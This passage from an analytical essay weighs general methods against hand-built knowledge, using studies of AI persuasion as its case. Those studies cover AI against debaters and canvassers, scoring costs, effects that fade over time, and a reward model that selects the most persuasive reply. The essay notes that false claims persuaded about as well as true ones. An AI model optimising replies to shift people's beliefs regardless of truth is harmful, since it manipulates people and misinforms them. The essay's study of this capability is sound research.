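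Some of the humans were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI raised it by another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

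The AI's advantage came largely from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

So general methods can beat experts at a task that looks hard to score. These outcomes could be scored, since an attitude rating and a donation are both numbers, but the scores were not cheap. A typical conversation about policy took 14 minutes, and participants earned about £12 an hour, so each score cost roughly £2.80. At that price, one score for each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would have cost nearly £14 million.

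The scores also depended on when the researchers collected them. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The immediate rating would therefore give a developer a poor measure of lasting changes in opinion. It also wouldn't show whether people were well informed, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

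In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) optimised AI against such scores. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, a language model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected one. They compared this method with several other ways of making AI more persuasive.

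| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much pre-training computation | 1.59 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with developers' own chat models | 0.63 |
| Imitating 9,000 persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

The first row supports the compute-and-data reading, because models became more persuasive with scale even though most had no training in persuasion. The trend was clear among models the researchers had prepared in the same way, but not reliable among commercial models, whose developers had trained them differently. The second row supports the verifiability reading, because a score for the task itself helped open models more than a tenfold increase in computation did.

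Most of the models' persuasive ability carried over from other training rather than coming from either of these. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the models already shifted opinions by an average of 8.3 points. That other training probably included human ratings of chat answers, and a model that learns to please raters may also learn to convince people.

The 2026 experiments used ordinary commercial models, without the reward model. For the policy conversations, researchers prompted the models to rely on information, which had performed best as a strategy in the earlier study. Scoring therefore still contributed something, but researchers used the scores to choose a prompt rather than to train the model.

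Persuasion is a counterexample to the claim that general methods do well only where scores are easy to obtain. It fits the weaker claim from the discussion of pre-training, that a general method needs some scalable score and that improvement in this score must carry over to the real task. The research experiments fit that claim too, if what the agents learned carried over to engineering but not to choosing ideas. But nobody yet has a good way to predict which tasks will benefit, so the weaker claim can fit almost any result afterwards.

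### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a general method with a hand-built system. Kirgis and colleagues compared AI with researchers, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with debaters and canvassers. People aren't hand-built systems in Sutton's sense, because they learned most of what they know from experience.

The 2025 tests of persuasion theories come a little closer to comparing human knowledge with general methods. Besides the prompt about facts, Hackenburg and colleagues tried instructions based on psychological research, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a style built on listening and personal stories). Both made the models less persuasive than the plain instruction did. Since the prompt about facts had helped, the effect of human knowledge about persuasion was mixed. But the same general models did the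 persuading every time, so the study tested different advice to a general system and didn't compare that system with an alternative.

IBM's Project Debater, which combined many separately engineered parts, debated champions in public in 2019. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems could not match the rhetoric of professional debaters. Today's general models beat such debaters at persuasion, much as Sutton would expect. This comparison is suggestive, but it isn't controlled either, because the two tests had different formats and took place years apart, and Project Debater also used machine learning.

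Slow progress by general methods is not evidence that hand-built knowledge works better unless the two are compared, because people who build in knowledge by hand also lack a cheap way to score their work. Suppose a charity writes a script for a chatbot and wants to know whether to open with a story or a statistic. If people's responses have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 1,600 conversations for each version. At £2.80 per conversation, that one decision costs about £9,000, and a script contains many such decisions.

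Hand-built knowledge may have one advantage here, because a correct theory can replace many trials. Welling's argument about scarce data also applies to scarce judgements. But a physicist can rely on her theory of falling objects because others have tested it thoroughly. Moral reframing and deep canvassing also had research behind them, yet it took thousands of scored conversations to find that they made these models less persuasive.

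The donation experiment could supply the missing comparison. Canvassers could write the rules for a scripted chatbot, and the chatbot and a language model could each get the same number of paid conversations to improve. The researchers could then give the language model ten times as much computation but no more conversations. The result would support the verifiability reading if the script kept up, and would support the compute-and-data reading if it fell further behind.
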